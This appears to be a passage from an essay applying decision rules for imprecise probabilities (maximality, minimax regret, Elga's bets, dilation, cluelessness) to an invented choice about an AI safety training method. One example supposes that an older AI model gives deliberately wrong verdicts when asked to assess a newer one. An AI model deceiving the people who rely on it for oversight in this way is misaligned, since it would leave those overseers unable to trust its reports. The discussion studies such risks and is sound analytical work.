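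Giving each threat model its own range can also make the verdict look more uncertain than it is. Suppose the credence in a seizure of power runs from 0.05 to 0.6 as well. If every pairing of credences is possible, the score could be anywhere from +40.2 million to −91.8 million. But the evaluator may mainly be unsure how capable AI will become, so that each committee member gives the two threat models the same credence. The score then runs from −3.8 million to −47.8 million, and the whole committee favours the method. To see this agreement, the evaluator has to record each member's credences in both threat models together, instead of one range per threat.

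### Maximality, worst cases and regret

*Maximality* rules out an option only if another option is better on every probability in the set. With the other credences fixed again, the training method is better at a probability of 0.6 and refusing it is better at 0.05, so both are permissible. This doesn't make them equally good, since saving one extra life would then make the method the better choice. Under maximality, refusing would still be permissible if an improved version of the method saved a million more people, because at 0.05 even that version would result in about 31 million more deaths than refusing.

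The verdict can depend on exactly where the range ends. Maximality requires the method if the lowest credence is 0.26 but permits refusing if it is 0.25. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that plausibility fades gradually, with no sharp boundary between admissible and inadmissible probabilities. The most extreme probabilities in the set are the most arbitrary to include, yet under maximality a single one of them can block a preference.

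*Worst-case expected value* means judging each option by the probability in the set that makes it look worst, then picking the option whose worst case is least bad. If the company applies this rule to net scores, it refuses the method, because the method's worst score is +32.2 million and refusing always scores zero. If it applies the rule to total expected deaths, it uses the method. The worst case for both options is then a credence of 0.6, which gives 424 million expected deaths with the method and 480 million without it.

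The advice changes because a net score treats refusing as risk-free, which leaves the 480 million deaths expected without the method out of the comparison. If everyone already used the method, an evaluator could just as well score the decision to give it up. That decision has a worst case of +55.8 million, so the same rule would favour keeping the method. The rule favours whichever option the evaluator takes as the baseline when it is applied to net scores.

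Elga attributes one version of this rule to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who compare options by their lowest expected utility. The rule should therefore be applied to total risk. But this gives the same result as assuming that the highest credence in misalignment is correct. The method is acceptable under the rule whenever the top of the range is above 0.25, even if the bottom is zero.

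*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one available. If the company uses the method, its regret is greatest at 0.05, where refusing would have saved 32.2 million expected lives. If it refuses, its regret is greatest at 0.6, where the method would have saved 55.8 million. Using the method therefore minimizes maximum regret. The result is the same for net scores and total risk, because regret is a difference between options.

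Adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse this recommendation. Suppose the company could instead train its AI system to resist its operators' worst orders. In this invented example, that training prevents 42 million expected deaths from misuse and seizures of power but adds 3 points to the chance of takeover if the misalignment model is correct. At a credence of 0.05 in that model, the new method would save 30 million lives in expectation, which raises the maximum regret of the original method to 62.2 million. The new method's own maximum regret is about 158 million. Rejecting both methods now has the lowest maximum regret, still 55.8 million, so the rule recommends it, although the company has learned nothing new about the original method.

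### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on a range. He considers two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow."

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

A bookmaker offers a woman Bet A and then Bet B. She knows that both are coming, cares only about money, and will not change her mind about the rain between the two offers. Accepting both bets guarantees her $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

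With an exact credence, she would never refuse both bets. She would accept Bet A if her credence in rain were below 60 per cent and Bet B if it were above 40 per cent, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. But if her credence runs from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected value of Bet A ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality then lets her refuse each bet when it is offered, and the worst-case rule requires her to.

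An agent who follows minimax regret accepts both bets. But in a choice between two options like these, the rule always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, here 45 per cent. It favoured the training method over refusal because the midpoint in that case, 0.325, is above the break-even credence of 0.25. Elga's objection to acting on the midpoint therefore applies to minimax regret too. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is odd for it to fix betting odds at exactly 45 per cent.

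He also rejects rules that make the woman's second choice depend on her first. Her refusal of Bet A is no evidence about the weather, so it shouldn't make her more confident of rain and lead her to accept Bet B. Other rules would require her to follow a plan or avoid foolish sequences of choices. Under those rules, she might have to accept Bet B only because she had refused Bet A, even though the money at stake in Bet B is the same either way.

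Jake Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out in reply that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele note that this rule has counterintuitive results elsewhere and defend rules that allow refusing both bets. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) and argues that decisions spread over time are evidence in favour of imprecise credences. She compares such choices to moral dilemmas, in which people also feel torn between conflicting verdicts.

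A company could make the same mistake with safety measures. Suppose it can add a safeguard to the training method that prevents 45 million expected deaths from misuse and seizures of power, but raises the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points if the misalignment model is correct. On its own, the safeguard saves 37 million expected lives at a credence of 0.05 in that model, but causes 51 million additional expected deaths at 0.6. Together, the method and the safeguard save 4.8 million expected lives at every credence, because their effects on takeover cancel. Maximality would allow a committee to reject both if it considered them at separate meetings. If the committee compared complete packages, maximality would rule out rejecting both.

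### White's coin

Roger White's objection concerns what happens when people with imprecise credences learn something. In his example, someone knows nothing about a claim X. White writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the markings that show which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" showing.

Before the toss, the person's credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now that "X" has come up, the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the credence in heads must equal the credence in X, which is the whole range from 0 to 1. The credence in heads would have widened to the same range if "not X" had come up. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. White argues that people who know what their credence will be after the toss, whichever side comes up, ought to have that credence already,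 but 0.5 is surely the right credence for a fair coin.

One reply is that each committee member responds correctly. A member who was sure of X learns that the coin landed heads, and a member who was sure X was false learns that it landed tails. The writing is irrelevant only to a member whose credence in X was exactly 0.5. The two possible results also leave the committee with different opinions overall, even though the range for heads is the same after both. The reply doesn't solve one problem. Free information never makes decisions worse in expectation for someone with exact credences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that dilation partly undermines this result.

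Something similar could happen when one AI system checks another. An evaluator who is 50 per cent confident that a new model is misaligned asks an older model whether the new one is aligned. The older model will answer correctly if it is honest and incorrectly if it is deceptive. If the evaluator has no idea which it is, either answer will widen their credence in misalignment from 50 per cent to the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. But if they are 70 to 95 per cent sure that the older model is honest, the answer "aligned" will lower their credence to between 5 and 30 per cent. It would therefore be sensible to study the older model's honesty before asking for its verdict.

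Ordinary evidence also never narrows a range from 0 to 1, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. The range from 0.05 to 0.6 does respond to evidence. Evidence at least 6.4 times as likely if the misalignment model is right as if it is wrong raises the whole range above the break-even credence, and evidence 4.5 times as likely if the model is wrong brings the whole range below it.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

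These calculations assume that the evaluator knows which effects to add up, but almost any decision also has large effects that nobody can foresee. Evaluators can reasonably ignore these effects when they have no reason to expect them to favour one option over another. Greaves describes a harder situation, *complex cluelessness*, in which evaluators have good reasons to think the effects favour one option, other good reasons to think they favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

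Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this problem with maximality. If indirect effects matter far more than direct ones and are this hard to judge, each option may be better under some reasonable assignment of probabilities. He concludes that many of effective altruists' proposed priorities are in tension with plausible principles of rational choice. Even the choice between a charity that prevents malaria deaths and one that grants wishes to ill children is no longer obvious.

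Another difficulty is *unawareness*: nobody has thought of some possible outcomes, and people have only a vague idea of others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that caring about all consequences equally therefore gives someone no reason to prefer any strategy to another. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future full of paperclips and one in which AI leaves humans a share of space, and the evidence does not determine how likely each is. Everything nobody has thought of goes into a *catch-all* hypothesis, which is even harder to value. The ideas people have are also a biased sample, because they depend on people's interests and whom they talk to.

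His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes: control by AI, control by benevolent humans, control by malevolent humans, and everything else. He then gives ranges for each outcome's value and for how the research changes its probability. He deliberately made up the numbers to show that nothing determines what they should be. The table gives three pairs of estimates that fit his ranges, with value measured on an arbitrary scale.

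| What differs between the two estimates | Net value of the research |
|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 or −0.0122 |
| The research lowers the chance of AI takeover by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 points | +0.0005 or −0.0045 |
| All the probability taken from AI takeover goes to benevolent humans, or most of it goes to unforeseen outcomes | +0.0010 or −0.0003 |

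A safety measure can fail because it doesn't have its intended effect, or because that effect is less valuable than it seemed. Safety research, for instance, might raise the chance of takeover by making companies complacent.

Greaves and MacAskill disagree with DiGiovanni about how wide the ranges should be. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they understate how badly such work could backfire. The ranges in his example allow for backfires, but he invented those ranges. The example therefore shows only that wide ranges can leave it unclear whether the work does more good than harm in expectation, and gives no independent reason to make the ranges that wide.

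DiGiovanni (2026) collects other objections in *Cluelessness*, including that people make ordinary decisions well enough without foreseeing everything. He replies that people understand the relevant mechanisms much better in those cases, and that a judgment becomes arbitrary only when the verdict depends on how someone fills in the missing details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* challenges him on where that point lies, since he gives no exact boundary between problems people understand well enough to trust their best guess and problems they don't.

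His argument is strongest against totals such as 10^17 lives, which depend on everything that happens for millions of centuries. It is weaker against an evaluator who counts only deaths in the next few decades, because that evaluator faces fewer unforeseen effects and could eventually observe some of the results.

### Giving weight to a threat nobody has modelled

An evaluator could add a row to the net risk score for threats that nobody has described. The total in the original example is −7.775 million, so a small increase in risk from such threats would reverse the verdict. If the training method raises the overall probability of extinction from unmodelled threats by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 8 million expected deaths and the total becomes positive.

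Leaving out the row assumes that the unknown effects cancel exactly. DiGiovanni objects that this assumption fails when new effects are discovered. Finding an unexpected way for a measure to backfire should change expectations about what else might be missing, and there is no reason for those changes to balance. Opinion about superintelligence has reversed since Bostrom's 2002 list, which shows how much such expectations can change.

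An evaluator can reasonably believe that unmodelled threats exist but have no idea whether a particular training method makes them better or worse. A range from −0.1 to +0.1 points would express this, and the total would then run from about −15.8 million to +0.2 million. Maximality would permit either choice. But the 0.1 is as arbitrary as an exact number would be, and with a range from −0.09 to +0.09, the entire range of totals would favour the method.

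Some capabilities have a predictable effect on unknown dangers in general. A capability that greatly speeds up technological change leaves people less time to notice any new threat. Food stores and backup communications would help people survive many disasters that nobody has imagined. These effects are reasons to enter a positive number for speed and a negative one for preparation, but they are little help in deciding how large the numbers should be.

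### Finding the input that would flip the verdict

An evaluator who can't settle on a value for every input can still find out which inputs matter by using *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input at a time and recording when the verdict reverses. The results for the original example are as follows.

| Input | Original value | Value at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in misalignment | 0.3 | 0.25 |
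| Effect on takeover | −2 points | −1.68 points |
| Credence in a seizure of power | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Effect on a seizure of power | +1 point | +1.19 points |
| Effect on misuse | +0.5 points | +17.8 points |
| Credence in misuse | 0.9 | None |

A better estimate of misuse would almost certainly not change the decision, but a change of less than a fifth in any of the first four inputs could reverse it. Smaller errors can also reverse it when combined. For example, if the credence in misalignment falls by a tenth and the credence in a seizure of power rises by a tenth, the score becomes about +1 million.

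The *value of information* is how much better a decision would be, on average, if the evaluator learned something first. Suppose research could establish for certain whether the misalignment model is correct. If it is, the company would use the method and save 119.8 million expected lives. If it isn't, the company would refuse the method and avoid 40.2 million expected deaths. Waiting for the answer would therefore save c × 119.8 million more expected lives than refusing immediately, and (1 − c) × 40.2 million more than using the method immediately.

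Across the range from 0.05 to 0.6, the first of these gains is at least 6 million lives and the second at least 16 million. So if the delay loses fewer than 6 million expected lives, waiting is better than either immediate choice at every credence in the range, and is required even under maximality. An evaluator who cannot decide whether to use the method may therefore still be able to decide to find out more.

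Real research is less reliable. A test that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time is still worth at least 3.8 million expected lives at every credence in the range. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth about 18 million to someone whose credence is 0.25, but nothing to someone whose credence is 0.05 or 0.6, because they would make the same choice whatever the result.

Whether such research is possible depends on what kind of uncertainty misalignment involves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the uncertainty about the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise be zero and that research could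 help show whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to reveal what will happen. The asteroid comparison has limits because new AI models could change the risk, so researchers might have to repeat their tests for every generation.

### Measures that help across the whole range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making *resilience* the main response to catastrophic risk. By this they mean preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can reliably predict. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, AI failure reporting, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.

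Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposals "no regret" policies, because these would help however AI develops, but acknowledge that some are not. Releasing models openly, encouraging competition and having several regulators instead of one would prevent power from becoming concentrated, but could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That may be right if misalignment is unlikely, but it relies on the kind of probability judgment they want policymakers to avoid. Conversely, restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence but concentrate power.

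A measure that does some good at every credence may also be less valuable than a riskier one at some credences. Suppose a company can afford either the training method or a warning system that saves 5 million expected lives whatever the credence in misalignment. Maximality rules out doing nothing, because the warning system is always better, but it permits the training method, which saves more expected lives than the warning system at any credence above 0.28.

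When a company can do both, resilience may settle whether to use the method. Suppose independent courts, a free press and limits on who can command powerful AI systems reduce the method's effect on a permanent seizure of power from 1 point to 0.15 points. At the original credence of 0.5 in that threat, the structural entry falls from 40 million to 6 million. The score then ranges from −1.8 million at a credence of 0.05 in misalignment to −89.8 million at 0.6. Every committee member would approve the method, although they disagree about misalignment just as much as before.
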